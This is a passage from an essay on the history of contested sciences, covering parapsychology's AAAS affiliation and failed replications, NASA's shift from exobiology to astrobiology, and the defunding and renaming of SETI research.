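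Hövelmann's *A Path of Trial and Tribulation* introduces a first-hand account of these events by Douglas Dean, the chemist who prepared every application after the first. In 1969 Dean sent each of the twelve committee members about four and a half pounds of material, including the field's best recent papers and a list of some 50 graduate theses. This time both the committee and the board approved the application.

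The council met in Boston on 30 December. One delegate objected that parapsychology was a "null science" because the phenomena did not exist. Bentley Glass, who was chairing, said the committee thought the association was investigating "controversial or non-existent phenomena" but was satisfied that it used scientific methods and admitted critics as members. The anthropologist Margaret Mead then pointed out that parapsychologists used statistics and double blinds, and said that scientists had often investigated things the establishment didn't believe in. Dean, watching from the back, estimated that 160 to 180 delegates voted in favour and 30 to 35 against.

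The AAAS council had therefore approved the methods without endorsing any finding. Even some parapsychologists were uncomfortable with the outcome. Within weeks, two of the seven council members of their own association proposed resigning from the AAAS, but the other five outvoted them.

The physicist John Wheeler, then on the AAAS board, had opposed admission in 1969. In January 1979 he went to an AAAS meeting hoping to distance himself from parapsychologists who cited his views on quantum mechanics, and found three parapsychologists on his panel. In appendices to his talk, which The New York Review of Books printed that May, he asked the AAAS to vote parapsychology out. He wrote that every real science had hundreds of hard results and that he could not find one in parapsychology. He suggested requiring "one or two or three battle-tested findings" for membership. He objected to letting parapsychologists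 use the AAAS's name, but not to their doing the research or raising money for it.

This was unusually open boundary work, and Wheeler in effect proposed the results view as a rule for admission. His opponents replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that only further experiments could settle the matter. The AAAS kept the parapsychologists as an affiliate. Nearly thirty years later, Preposterous Universe's *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience* (2008) complained that they still displayed the affiliation prominently on their homepage.

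The sociologist James McClenon surveyed elite scientists in the AAAS in 1981. According to Weiler, in *Parapsychology's Journey to the Mainstream*, 69 percent considered parapsychology a legitimate science and 42 percent believed in psychic ability. Weiler strongly supports the field and reports the figures second-hand. He says at one point that the 42 percent refers only to people who answered the section on parapsychology, so it may well be too high for the whole group. If the figures are even roughly right, many scientists shared Mead's position that the research was legitimate whether or not psychic abilities existed.

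Dean had hoped affiliation would bring more secure jobs and easier funding, but there is little sign that it did. Hess notes that Rhine had lost the chance to set up graduate training in Duke's psychology department by moving his laboratory out of it. In 1987 a National Research Council committee found "no scientific justification" in 130 years of research for the existence of psychic phenomena. Parapsychologists complained that the committee included two prominent sceptics and had tried to suppress a favourable report it had commissioned. The field has also stayed tiny. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* compares its 150 years of serious publications to about three months of work by today's experimental psychologists.

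### The ganzfeld experiments

Starting in 1974, many parapsychologists switched from card tests to the ganzfeld, German for "whole field". The participant lies back in an armchair with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes, a red light shining on them and steady noise in the headphones. For 15 to 30 minutes the participant describes whatever comes to mind. In the usual version, a sender in a distant room looks at a randomly chosen picture or film clip. The participant then tries to pick it out from a set of four, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

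In the mid-1980s Charles Honorton, one of the inventors of the method, pooled 28 studies and found a hit rate of 38 percent. The psychologist Ray Hyman pointed out flaws in his analysis. The two then wrote a joint statement, quoted in *Stage 2 Registered Report* (Tressoldi and Storm, 2024), agreeing that there was an overall effect that "cannot reasonably be explained by selective reporting or multiple analysis". This was a real concession from Hyman, a sceptic, but it ruled out only those two explanations. Others remained possible, such as poor randomisation or ordinary clues that reached the participant.

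Hyman and Honorton also set guidelines for better experiments. A set of computer-controlled studies that followed the guidelines had a hit rate of 32.2 percent. Another 30 studies, from 1987 to 1997, had an average effect close to zero, although the statistician Jessica Utts counted 327 hits in their 1,198 trials, or about 27 percent.

That looks like a steady decline towards chance, but supporters have found larger effects in later studies. Two of these supporters, Tressoldi and Storm, combined 113 results from 1974 to 2020 and found an average hit rate about 6.8 percentage points above chance, with no sign of a decline over the years. They also calculated two averages that are less sensitive to unusual studies, and both were near zero. They dismissed these as uninformative because the studies varied so much, which seems hasty.

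Most of those studies were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to one hypothesis and one analysis. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to doubt the pooled result, and adds that about 40 percent of the studies had not been peer reviewed. Pooling studies reduces the effect of luck, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share.

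### Bem's experiments and their replications

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal as evidence that people can sense the future. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the answer only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, participants were right 53.1 percent of the time over 1,560 trials, and with other pictures they did no better than chance. The erotic pictures produced 48 more hits than expected by chance, or about 2.4 standard deviations. This result was far less striking than 600 hits with Rhine's cards, but psychologists could not easily dismiss it because Bem had used methods much like their own.

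Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated this experiment. Beforehand, a panel of 15 people who favoured Bem's interpretation and 14 who opposed it revised the plan until they agreed on it. The data went to a public repository as participants made their guesses. Experimenters had to film a practice session and show that they could follow the instructions, and outside auditors checked the work.

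Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people in 37,836 erotic trials, and 49.89 percent of the guesses were right. Bem's rate would have produced about 1,160 more correct guesses than chance predicts, but the laboratories recorded about 40 fewer than chance predicts. The experiment was very likely to detect a true rate of 51 percent or more but could easily have missed a rate of 50.2 percent, so a supporter can still believe in an effect much smaller than the one Bem reported.

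Walleczek and colleagues then ran three more replications online, with 26,483 people. The table gives the results for erotic pictures in the standard version of each experiment.

| Experiment | Trials | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bem (2011) | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| Kekecs and colleagues | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, second | 127,000 | 49.65% |
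| Walleczek and colleagues, third | 217,800 | 50.07% |

In Walleczek and colleagues' first experiment, people guessed slightly worse than chance. Nobody had predicted this, so the researchers designed the second experiment to test it, and the low rate appeared again (p = 0.013, meaning that luck would produce so large a deviation about once in 77 tries). If they had stopped there, they could have announced a preregistered confirmation, but the low rate disappeared in the third and largest experiment. They had also tested the procedure with a random number generator in place of the participants and found no bias in the equipment. They still thought a fluke or some other artefact more plausible than a psychic effect.

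### Did critics apply unusual standards?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch subtitled their 1979 essay on parapsychology "Nothing unscientific is happening". They argued that opponents often relied on tactics that would not count against an ordinary field, such as flatly refusing to believe the results or alleging fraud without evidence. Hess describes a similar trap in publishing. Mainstream journals reject parapsychology papers, so parapsychologists start their own journals, and mainstream editors can then tell them to publish there. One professor told Hess that a funding agency sent her what it called summaries of all the reviews of her rejected proposal. She later met a reviewer whose favourable comments were not among them.

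Parapsychologists also seem more willing than mainstream psychologists to publish their failures. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compare how often researchers report support for hypotheses they had not registered in advance. In parapsychology the figure was 28 percent in one comparison and 47 percent in another, while in similar comparisons from mainstream psychology it ranged from about 66 to 96 percent. Parapsychology's rates may also be lower because the effects it studies don't exist.

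The critics' best argument is that the effects shrink when controls tighten. Since 2012 a unit at Edinburgh University has run a registry where parapsychologists post their study plans before collecting data, and its administrators ask for changes to almost every plan. Wiseman and Watt found that the data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses registered there, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals. Researchers chose whether to register, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the difference is large and consistent with the replications of Bem's experiments.

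A supporter could reasonably point out that 16 percent is still more than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Wiseman and Watt reply that registration can't prevent ordinary clues from leaking to participants or fix poor randomisation. Some of the registered studies had also never posted results.

Collins later described a more general difficulty he called the experimenter's regress. When two laboratories disagree about a disputed effect, people judge which one did the experiment properly by whether it got the result they expected. Some parapsychologists have made this worse by suggesting that a sceptical experimenter's psychic powers can suppress the effect, which would excuse any failure to find it. The panel for the 2023 replication was a good answer to the regress, since both sides had to say what a proper experiment looked like before they knew the outcome.

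So the sociologists are probably right that critics held parapsychology to unusual standards, but the standards were mostly reasonable. Tressoldi and Storm calculated that their ganzfeld data fit a real effect about 90 times better than no effect. A reader who started by giving telepathy one chance in a million should then give it about one in 11,000, and would still think a hidden flaw in the experiments was much more likely. If large, closely watched experiments had kept finding the effect, that reader would eventually have had to change their mind.

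Rabeyron (2020), a researcher in the field, argues in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* that its results lead to a paradox, which raises the question of whether the scientific method suits the subject at all. Questioning the method may be an honest response to decades of unstable results, but it gives up the argument that persuaded the AAAS council, that parapsychologists used the same methods as other scientists.

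### What survived, and what psychologists took up

Parapsychologists mostly neglected survival after death once Rhine had moved the field into the laboratory, as the loss view predicts, but some research on it continued. From 1969 the psychiatrist Ian Stevenson built a group at the University of Virginia that studied mediums, near-death experiences and children who claimed to remember past lives. Stevenson had been president of the Parapsychological Association, but he left it in 1986, saying that it admitted people without proper credentials. Sommer suspects that colleagues' opposition to research outside the laboratory was also a reason he left.

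The affiliation with the AAAS has lasted too, and the Parapsychological Association's *international liaisons* page still mentions it. This counts against a strict form of the results view, which implies that the field should have lost its standing long ago. But affiliation requires very little of the AAAS, whereas a university that hires a parapsychologist has to use a post that could have gone to someone else.

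Psychologists have made good use of the field's methods. Wiseman and Watt credit parapsychologists with helping to develop randomisation and blind testing, and with early work on the unreliability of eyewitnesses. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a scheme that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson started at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the 1970s, under which the journal reviewed studies before researchers collected the data. Between 1976 and 1992, 8.4 percent of the results in papers reviewed this way were significant, compared with 28.4 percent in the journal's other papers.

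Johnson's scheme seems to have preceded later reforms more than it caused them, since Wiseman and colleagues were still trying to publicize it in 2019. Bem's paper had a much more direct effect. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists it among the events that set off psychology's reforms in the 2010s. Because ordinary methods had produced evidence that people sense the future, psychologists had to question other results from those methods. Some began registering their studies in 2012. A year later, *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to review studies before data collection, 37 years after Johnson's journal had begun doing so.

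## From exobiology to astrobiology at NASA

Astrobiologists look for life beyond Earth but, like parapsychologists, they have not found evidence of their main subject that other scientists accept. Yet NASA has paid for the search for more than sixty years, and astrobiology now has its own journals, conferences and university posts. Its researchers gained this acceptance by adding questions they could answer sooner to the question of alien life. This approach might protect a field's founding question, but it might also lead researchers to neglect it.

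### A science without a subject

NASA's graphic history *Astrobiology* (Voytek, Billings and Gronstal, 2021) begins the story in 1957, just after the Soviet Union launched the first satellites. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that spacecraft would carry microbes from Earth to other planets and spoil any chance of studying life there, or bring harmful microbes back to Earth. He urged NASA to make the search for life a priority. The National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science* credits him with coining the word "exobiology" for this search. His article *Exobiology* (1960), in *Science*, presented the subject to other scientists.

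In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote of exobiology that "this 'science' has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (quoted in Today in Science History). He was right, but some critics also had a financial motive. *The Living Universe* (Dick and Strick 2004), a history that NASA helped to fund, reports that biologists feared losing money to the new subject. Taking NASA's money could also hurt a career. The microbiologist Wolf Vishniac received the first exobiology grant, $4,485 in 1959, to develop a device for detecting microbes. Years later the National Institutes of Health turned down one of his applications, and he heard unofficially that it had ranked low because he was "'NASAing' around".

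NASA's own accounts differ on when the exobiology programme began. Voytek and colleagues give 1960, as does a NASA page from 2008, but a later NASA page gives 1970. The earlier date fits the records better, because NASA opened a life sciences office in March 1960 and was soon making large exobiology grants. The two NASA pages also give different dates for the astrobiology programme, 1996 and 1998.

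Exobiologists had a partial answer to Simpson long before anyone changed the field's name. They studied how life began on Earth to learn what to look for elsewhere. Richard Young, who ran the programme from 1967, liked to fund unusual work that other agencies had rejected. In 1971 his programme gave $15,000 to Lynn Margulis, whom the National Science Foundation had turned down. She argued that parts of complex cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently, a theory biologists now widely accept. NASA also supported Carl Woese, who announced in 1977 that a large group of microbes, the archaea, are as different from bacteria as people are. Neither discovery depended on finding life elsewhere, but most of the programme's money still went on preparing to look for life on Mars.

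### What the Viking landers tested

Two Viking landers touched down on Mars in July and September 1976. Each had three experiments for detecting microbes, which shared a box about 30 centimetres on a side. A mechanical arm scooped up soil, and each experiment tested it for a different sign of life:

- **Pyrolytic release:** the soil sat under a lamp in gas containing radioactive carbon. Anything living by photosynthesis would take up the carbon, which the instrument could detect later by baking the soil.
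- **Gas exchange:** the instrument wetted the soil, added nutrients and measured any change in the gases above it.
- **Labelled release:** the instrument added nutrients containing radioactive carbon. Microbes that consumed them should give off radioactive gas.

All three experiments produced some response on their first runs. The photosynthesis result did not recur. In the gas exchange experiment, the soil gave off oxygen when it got wet, but soil heated to 145°C for more than three hours, which should have killed anything alive, still gave off about half as much.

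The labelled release result was harder to dismiss. Radioactive gas appeared within minutes, and soil first heated to 160°C for three hours produced none. Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, later recalled asking seven colleagues to secretly write down a temperature that would separate a living cause from a chemical one. They all chose 50°C. Heating the soil to 51°C then almost eliminated the response, but by Levin's account his colleagues took back their answers.

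Results from another instrument settled the matter for most of the team. It heated soil and searched the vapours for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that make up life on Earth. It found none, down to a few parts per billion, although meteorites should have been delivering them to Mars. The biochemist Juan Oró suggested that ultraviolet light was creating peroxides in the soil, which would destroy organic matter and also break down formate, one of Levin's nutrients, into carbon dioxide. The amount of gas fit his explanation, because formate supplied one of the 17 carbon atoms in the nutrients and the gas contained about one-seventeenth of their carbon. A second dose of nutrients produced no more gas, though living microbes would presumably have kept consuming them.

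Levin never accepted this, and later researchers argued that the instrument would have missed some of the organic molecules most likely to be on Mars. The question was therefore more open than most people thought, but NASA treated it as closed and did not reach Mars successfully again until 1997. Exobiologists had tied their programme to Viking. Cyril Ponnamperuma, who had led origin-of-life research at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, said in 1982 that NASA's managers now "need to know where to stick it in".

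### Ames needs a purpose

Ames nearly lost this research in 1995. NASA was cutting its budget, and a white paper of 2 February proposed that centres stop duplicating one another's work and that Ames give up life and planetary science. Bill Berry, who oversaw that work at Ames, drafted what amounted to a plan for shutting it down. In mid-March one of his managers, Lynn Harper, urged him to argue instead that having biologists, astronomers and earth scientists in one place was a strength if they all studied life in the universe.

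Berry made this case to senior officials on 26 and 27 March. Wesley Huntress, the head of space science, liked the plan but disliked the title "Life in the Universe", and suggested "astrobiology". A writer had used the word in a French magazine in 1935, but few scientists had taken it up. On 19 May NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, named Ames the lead centre for astrobiology, according to the NASA Astrobiology Institute's *NAI History*. By the end of May Huntress was also proposing an institute, which Ames would form with universities and local industry.

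The name came out of an office dispute about budgets, and Ames would probably have survived just as well under the title Huntress disliked. His choice gave Ames something to lead other than the exobiology programme, which headquarters already ran. But the new name brought in very little money at first. One division at headquarters gave about $100,000, and the heads of the life science and earth science offices initially opposed the idea. Harper said Goldin "never came through with money, but he helped".

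### The Martian meteorite

On 7 August 1996, more than sixteen months after Huntress suggested the name, NASA announced that a meteorite from Antarctica might contain traces of ancient Martian life. Scientists knew the rock was from Mars because its oxygen isotopes matched those of a group of meteorites, some of which held trapped gas similar to the Martian air that Viking had measured.

David McKay and his colleagues, most of them at NASA's Johnson Space Center, had found four possible signs of life in the rock: carbonate globules that might have formed in water at temperatures life could survive, magnetic crystals like those some bacteria make, organic molecules, and tiny shapes that looked like bacteria. They admitted that each could be explained without life, but argued that life was the best explanation for finding all four so close together. This argument depends on the assumption that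 no lifeless process would produce several of them in one place.

NASA invited a critic, the fossil expert J. William Schopf, to speak at its press conference. He pointed out that the same kind of organic molecule turns up in many meteorites, and that the shapes were too small to hold what a living cell needs. McKay's team later conceded that some of the shapes were probably artefacts of the microscopy, and that about three-quarters of the magnetic crystals had formed without life. Dick and Strick thought that by 2004 most researchers in the field leaned strongly against life as the explanation.

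The announcement still had a great effect. President Clinton spoke about it that day, and Vice President Gore organised a meeting on what it might mean. Dick and Strick call it the most important impetus for the creation of astrobiology, which is hard to reconcile with their own chronology. *Astrobiology Has Arrived* (Cowing, 2017), a memoir by a journalist who attended the first astrobiology workshop in September 1996, also puts the meteorite first and the proposal of the name afterwards. Documents from 1995 show this order is wrong, though the mistake is understandable because the workshop took place a month after the announcement.

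The meteorite probably contributed much more to astrobiology's budget than to its name. In May 1998 NASA chose eleven teams for the new institute from more than fifty applications and gave them about $4 million for the first year. By 2002 the institute's budget was about $40 million. Some of that increase must be due to other discoveries. Astronomers had announced the first planet around a Sun-like star in October 1995, and in 1996 the Galileo spacecraft sent back pictures suggesting that Jupiter's moon Europa has an ocean under its ice. The meteorite was also not the reason NASA returned to Mars, because two spacecraft were already due to leave for it that winter.

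Outside events mattered more than the name, as the results view predicts, but that view has trouble explaining why the most influential of them was a finding that most specialists came to reject. The finding had influence because politicians and the public already wanted to know about life on Mars.

### Questions that pay off sooner

In July 1998 about 150 scientists met at Ames to decide what astrobiologists should study. Their roadmap has ten goals, and only one is directly about whether there is, or ever was, life elsewhere in the solar system. Another is to work out how to recognise life on distant worlds. Researchers could make progress on most of the others even if there is no life beyond Earth.

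Some of these goals concern the origin of life. Louis Allamandola's team at Ames shone ultraviolet light on simulated space ice and produced complex organic molecules. He later worked with Jason Dworkin, David Deamer and others to make molecules in such ice that assemble themselves into membranes, which the first cells may have needed. These experiments are ordinary laboratory chemistry that other groups can repeat.

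Researchers also have plenty to study in life in extreme places. In 1977 scientists exploring hot springs on the Pacific floor found tubeworms and crabs living in total darkness, in communities dependent on bacteria that get energy from chemicals instead of sunlight. Any life in Europa's ocean would have to live without sunlight too. Research on habitable planets has also grown large, because astronomers can measure how common planets are and work out which might have liquid water without knowing whether anything lives there.

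Scientists can practice judging disputed evidence on old rocks from Earth. Schopf, who had sharply criticized the claims about the meteorite, had described fossil bacteria in Australian rock about 3.5 billion years old. In 2002 a team led by Martin Brasier of Oxford argued that these were mineral deposits rather than fossils, and the two groups' papers appeared side by side in *Nature*. Since specialists disagreed even about rocks they could visit, they need better tests before anyone brings samples back from Mars.

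So work on the surrounding questions partly prepares for the founding one. Viking's designers had to guess what Martian microbes might eat, and they knew so little about Martian soil that its chemistry made all their results hard to interpret. More work on soil chemistry and the limits of life would have helped them more than a fourth experiment.

The field also showed signs of the drift that the loss view predicts. At the first astrobiology science conference, in 2000, the most popular subject was the chemistry that came before life. Dick and Strick suspect this was because the old exobiology programme had funded that work. Searches for intelligent life were almost absent from the conference.

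### Is "astrobiology" a buzzword?

Howard Gest, a microbiologist at Indiana University who had served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on space microbiology in the 1960s, attacked the new name in an essay from about 2006, *The "Astrobiology" Fantasy of NASA*. He called the word an oxymoron that had become a buzzword. Since the only known biology is on Earth, he wrote, astrobiology is not a coherent field and the word merely expresses a hope. He complained that the institute's publicity made microbes from extreme places sound like a recent discovery, although Benjamin Volcani had found some in the Dead Sea in the 1940s. He also argued that nothing scientists learn about microbes on Earth is evidence of life elsewhere.

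Gest wanted to go back to "exobiology", defined as the search for extraterrestrial life. But Simpson had pointed out the same defect in that word some forty years earlier. It is arguably a worse name, because it covers only the part of the subject that nobody has found. Gest also implied that NASA created the institute to sustain its hopes as the meteorite claim collapsed, although Huntress had proposed an institute before anyone made that claim.

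Astrobiologists had already answered part of the charge. Baruch Blumberg, the Nobel laureate who became the institute's first director, wrote in 2002 that astrobiology was no longer a buzzword and was guiding research projects on Earth and in space. David Morrison, one of its founders at Ames, said that astrobiologists' work would define the field in time. People define most sciences that way, even if the answer sounds evasive. Gest is right that finding a microbe in a hot spring is not evidence of whether Mars has any, but careful astrobiologists need such finds only to help them decide which places are worth searching.

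### The programme since the institute closed

NASA closed the institute at the end of 2019 and replaced it with looser research networks. One is devoted to detecting life, and others cover ocean worlds, planets around other stars, and the chemistry and early evolution of life on Earth. From 2013, NASA had also moved much of astrobiology's instrument work and fieldwork into broader planetary programmes without "astrobiology" in their names. Estimates of NASA's current spending on astrobiology therefore depend on which programmes they include.

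The word "astrobiology" has also been disappearing from NASA's publicity. Cowing (2020), in *NASA Tries To Explain Its Astrobiology Shyness*, complained that the agency described its next Mars rover, which would look for signs of past life, without mentioning astrobiology. He had also found a long list of NASA's research contacts that left the word out. NASA apologised for that omission, calling it an oversight, but said it preferred "searching for life" in material for the public because the phrase was more specific. A reader of Cowing's site suspected a turf war, since calling the rover an astrobiology mission might give the astrobiology programme a say in the rover's design or a share of its cost.

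If NASA's explanation is true, the founding question has fared better than the name. Lederberg's successors needed a respectable word for the search for alien life, but NASA's press officers now find it easier to mention the search than to use the word. The missions partly support this. The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, and in September 2025 NASA announced that a rock it had drilled contained a possible sign of ancient microbes. Europa Clipper, which left Earth in October 2024, will study whether Europa could support life but was not built to detect it. Scientists are unlikely to settle what the Martian rock contains without studying it in a laboratory, and in 2025 the White House proposed cancelling the mission meant to fetch it.

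## SETI, the loss of federal money and the word technosignatures

Scientists in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), who mostly look for radio signals from other civilisations, lost their federal money while astrobiologists kept theirs. In 1992 NASA gave its SETI programme a dull technical name, and Congress cancelled the search a year later. In 2018 some members of Congress proposed funding the same kind of search under a newer term, "technosignatures". Few fields have tried a new name twice, and in this case politicians controlled the money.

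SETI researchers learned early to be discreet. In 1960 Frank Drake, an astronomer at the national radio observatory in West Virginia, pointed a telescope at two nearby stars and listened for about 150 hours. He chose the frequency that hydrogen emits partly because a colleague needed a receiver for that frequency to study gas clouds, so Drake could count the $2,000 cost of the equipment as part of the colleague's project. At least one later astronomer included a search in a survey of hydrogen in the same way. This worked as long as the searches cost almost nothing.

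### Ridicule in Congress

A NASA study that began at Ames in 1971 designed an array of about 1,000 large radio dishes, estimated to cost $10 billion. Nobody funded the array, but the study left the impression that looking for aliens was very expensive. For fiscal 1979 NASA asked for only $2 million, to start a five-year, $20 million plan. Cosmic Search's *Let's Get SETI Through Congress* complained that the appropriations committees had removed all $2 million, although the White House budget office and the committees that authorise programmes had approved it.

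In February 1978 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave NASA's SETI plan his monthly Golden Fleece Award for wasteful spending. He accused NASA of using the popularity of *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* to pay for "questionable searches for intelligence beyond our solar system", as quoted in CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*. Proxmire dropped his opposition in the 1980s after the famous astronomer Carl Sagan talked to him. NASA was still calling the programme SETI at the time, so Sagan's explanation had worked without a new name.

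NASA next proposed a "Microwave Observing Project". Congress gave it nothing for fiscal 1989 but funded it for 1990, according to *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Universe*. In April 1992 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee persuaded the House to strike $13.5 million for the search, about a tenth of one percent of NASA's budget, from a bill authorising the agency's spending. *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* quotes Duncan telling the House that the Associated Press had described the programme as "a search for space aliens". Congressional staff blamed such attacks on a "giggle factor", because mocking the search was an easy way for a politician to get into the newspapers.

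### The High Resolution Microwave Survey

On 1 October 1992, five months after Duncan's speech, NASA renamed its SETI work the High Resolution Microwave Survey. It also moved the work into Toward Other Planetary Systems, a programme for finding planets around other stars. Coulter and colleagues, who managed the survey and its science, give the date but no reason for the new name. NASA most likely wanted to avoid ridicule, though the search was moving from the life sciences division to the solar system exploration division and might have needed a new title anyway.

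The name was accurate, because the survey's receivers were designed to split the radio spectrum into as many as 30 million channels, some only about one hertz wide, and detect a spike in any of them. Natural radio sources spread their energy over a wide range of frequencies, so a very narrow signal suggests a transmitter. A team at Ames would examine hundreds of nearby stars closely, while one at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory would survey the whole sky with less sensitivity. According to NASA (2018), the plan was to spend $100 million over ten years.

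NASA's survey began observations on 12 October 1992 and lasted less than a year. Richard Bryan, a Democratic senator from Nevada, had already tried twice to end NASA's search. On 20 September 1993 he introduced an amendment to remove the survey's 1994 funding from a large spending bill, and the Senate passed the amendment that week. Bryan hoped this would be "the end of Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense", as quoted in Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*.

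*Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), puts the sum at $12.3 million out of $87 billion, or about one dollar in every 7,000. AIP gives the vote as 23–77, which must mean that 77 senators sided with Bryan. Other accounts describe a voice vote, so the count may come from a procedural motion just before it.

### Why the technical name didn't help

Bryan recognized the survey as the Microwave Observing Project, which both chambers had voted against the year before. He thought NASA had brought it back under a new name to hide it from them. The new name may have done some harm, since it let him accuse NASA of evasion as well as waste.

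His press secretary told The Independent that "no flying saucers have applied for flight clearance". John Rummel, a scientist on the programme, replied that his colleagues were studying "physical phenomena that could be the signals of intelligent life in space". He was trying to sound as technical as possible, but he had to mention intelligent life to explain why anyone would want the survey.

The survey's supporters also publicised it. NASA started it on the 500th anniversary of Columbus's landing, with celebrations at two telescopes. Sagan wrote about it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country, the day before Bryan introduced his amendment. A dull name can't hide a programme that its supporters are promoting, and NASA had to promote this one because public enthusiasm was the best argument for it.

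The Senate wasn't mainly looking for savings. In the same week it voted 59–40 to keep the space station, for which its bill provided $1,946 million, nearly 160 times as much. The station had a new name too, Space Station Alpha, but it had contractors and jobs in many states. The survey employed few people, so a senator could vote against it without upsetting many voters, though three senators spoke in its favor.

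The cut formally covered only one year. But the astronomer Jill Tarter, who had helped lead the search, recalls Bryan warning that NASA's whole budget would suffer if SETI appeared in it again. She says in Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) that SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at headquarters. The National Science Foundation also excluded SETI from its grants until 2000.

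### Living on donations

Tarter had helped found a non-profit, the SETI Institute, in the mid-1980s, partly because NASA's money was unreliable. The institute took over the part of the survey aimed at nearby stars and used equipment that NASA had already paid for. Sankaran (1994), in *Private Money Keeps Hunt For ETs Alive*, reports that the search was now called Project Phoenix, after the bird that rises from the ashes. Its new backers, who included Bernard Oliver of Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, evidently didn't need it to have a dull name. Over nearly a decade the project examined about 800 stars without finding a convincing signal.

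Allen then gave about $30 million for the first radio telescope built specifically for SETI. It was planned to have about 350 dishes, but costs rose and the money covered only 42. The telescope began operating in 2007 and shut down temporarily in 2011 when operating money ran out. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million over ten years to a project called Breakthrough Listen, matching the sum and period of NASA's cancelled survey, before adjusting for inflation. The astronomer Jason Wright of Penn State has written in Scientific American that the project's actual spending was far below that level.

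Donors kept research on the field's founding question going, but they could not easily maintain a profession. Wright wrote that only a handful of researchers were left, with almost no way to train more. He said in NASA's *Technosignatures and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) that without NASA's support, the field had no regular teaching, standard terms or textbook.

### From messages to traces of technology

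Tarter thought the name "SETI" was misleading because astronomers can't detect intelligence at a distance, only technology. By about 2007 she was using "technosignatures" for any sign of technological life, whether or not anyone meant to send it. The word was modeled on "biosignatures", signs of life such as gases from microbes, which NASA was already paying people to look for.

The new term covers much more than radio messages. A civilisation that uses a lot of energy must shed waste heat, which might show up as extra infrared light. Large structures could block some of a star's light, and industrial pollutants might be visible in a planet's atmosphere. Speakers at a NASA workshop in 2018 thought that the James Webb Space Telescope could probably detect chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals once common in refrigerators, if a planet had enough of them and the telescope observed it for long enough.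 Most of these ideas are old. In the 1960s, before SETI came to mean radio, physicists suggested searching for heat from huge structures.

The wider definition lets researchers use observations that other astronomers are already making. Astronomers looking for gases from microbes can record pollutants in the same spectrum. Drake did something close to this in 1960, but researchers no longer have to hide it.

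Wright uses the parallel between technosignatures and biosignatures to argue that NASA's priorities are inconsistent. He writes that there is no reason to assume signs of microbes are easier to find, since radio transmissions are among the most obvious signs of life on Earth. Microbes mostly stay on their own planet, but a species that travels through space could spread to many others. Technological life might therefore be found in more places than simple life, even if it arises much less often. He repeats a common joke that NASA spends billions looking for "stupid" life and almost nothing looking for intelligent life that might be trying to contact us.

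This argument makes a good case for spending something, but it gives little idea of how much, because nobody knows how often technology arises or how long it lasts. If civilisations spread as easily as Wright suggests, it is also more surprising that astronomers haven't noticed one. He replies that they have hardly looked. Tarter once compared the radio searches so far to a cup of water from an ocean, and Wright and his students later raised the estimate to a small swimming pool.

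He is less convincing when he says that searches are useful even if they find nobody. He cites pulsars, spinning stars whose regular pulses astronomers half-jokingly attributed to "little green men". But the astronomers who found pulsars in 1967 were not looking for aliens, so the discovery did not depend on SETI. His other example, better radio instruments, is stronger, but astrobiologists can point to many more useful results along the way, such as discoveries about life in hot springs.

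### The 2018 request and NASA's workshop

In spring 2018 a House bill proposed that NASA spend $10 million a year for two years on the search for "technosignatures, such as radio transmissions", according to *Congress Wants to Spend $10 Million to Search for Aliens*. Tarter told the article's reporter that passing the bill would be "a sea-change in Congressional attitude". The proposal came from Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee. Davis (2018) reports in *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is getting a signal boost* that John Culberson, another Texan interested in alien life, put similar language into a spending bill, but that the Senate's version had none.

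NASA responded with a workshop in Houston that September to learn what researchers were doing and how the agency might help, mainly through partnerships with private donors. The participants' 70-page report, released in December, covers past searches and the limits they have set, and suggests what to try next.

Michael New, a senior NASA research official, told the workshop that the agency had no outright ban on proposals to develop SETI technology. Several scientists objected that NASA hadn't welcomed them since the early 1990s. Pete Worden, who had run Ames before moving to Milner's organisation, agreed with the scientists, telling Davis that "you weren't going to get funded if [SETI] was your primary purpose". New was probably right about the rules, and Wright also says that no law prohibited the funding. But NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy said that "traditional SETI is not part of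 astrobiology", and few researchers would spend weeks on a proposal after reading that.

Linda Billings, a consultant to NASA's astrobiology programme and a self-described "SETI skeptic", defends the exclusion. She told Davis that the SETI community had been "relentlessly pressing NASA" for money since Congress cancelled the survey. She has also argued that SETI developed separately from astrobiology, and that listening with ground-based telescopes is outside the programme's scope. Nielsen (2019), in *SETI’s Charismatic Megafauna*, replies that SETI doesn't have to use ground-based telescopes and would benefit from ones in space.

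Billings's history is also doubtful. NASA's early SETI group was part of the exobiology office at Ames, and in 1992 Rummel was in charge of the science for both exobiology and the microwave survey. The two fields separated largely because Congress stopped funding SETI. Her better point is that enthusiasm within the SETI community doesn't show that other scientists want to share their budget with it.

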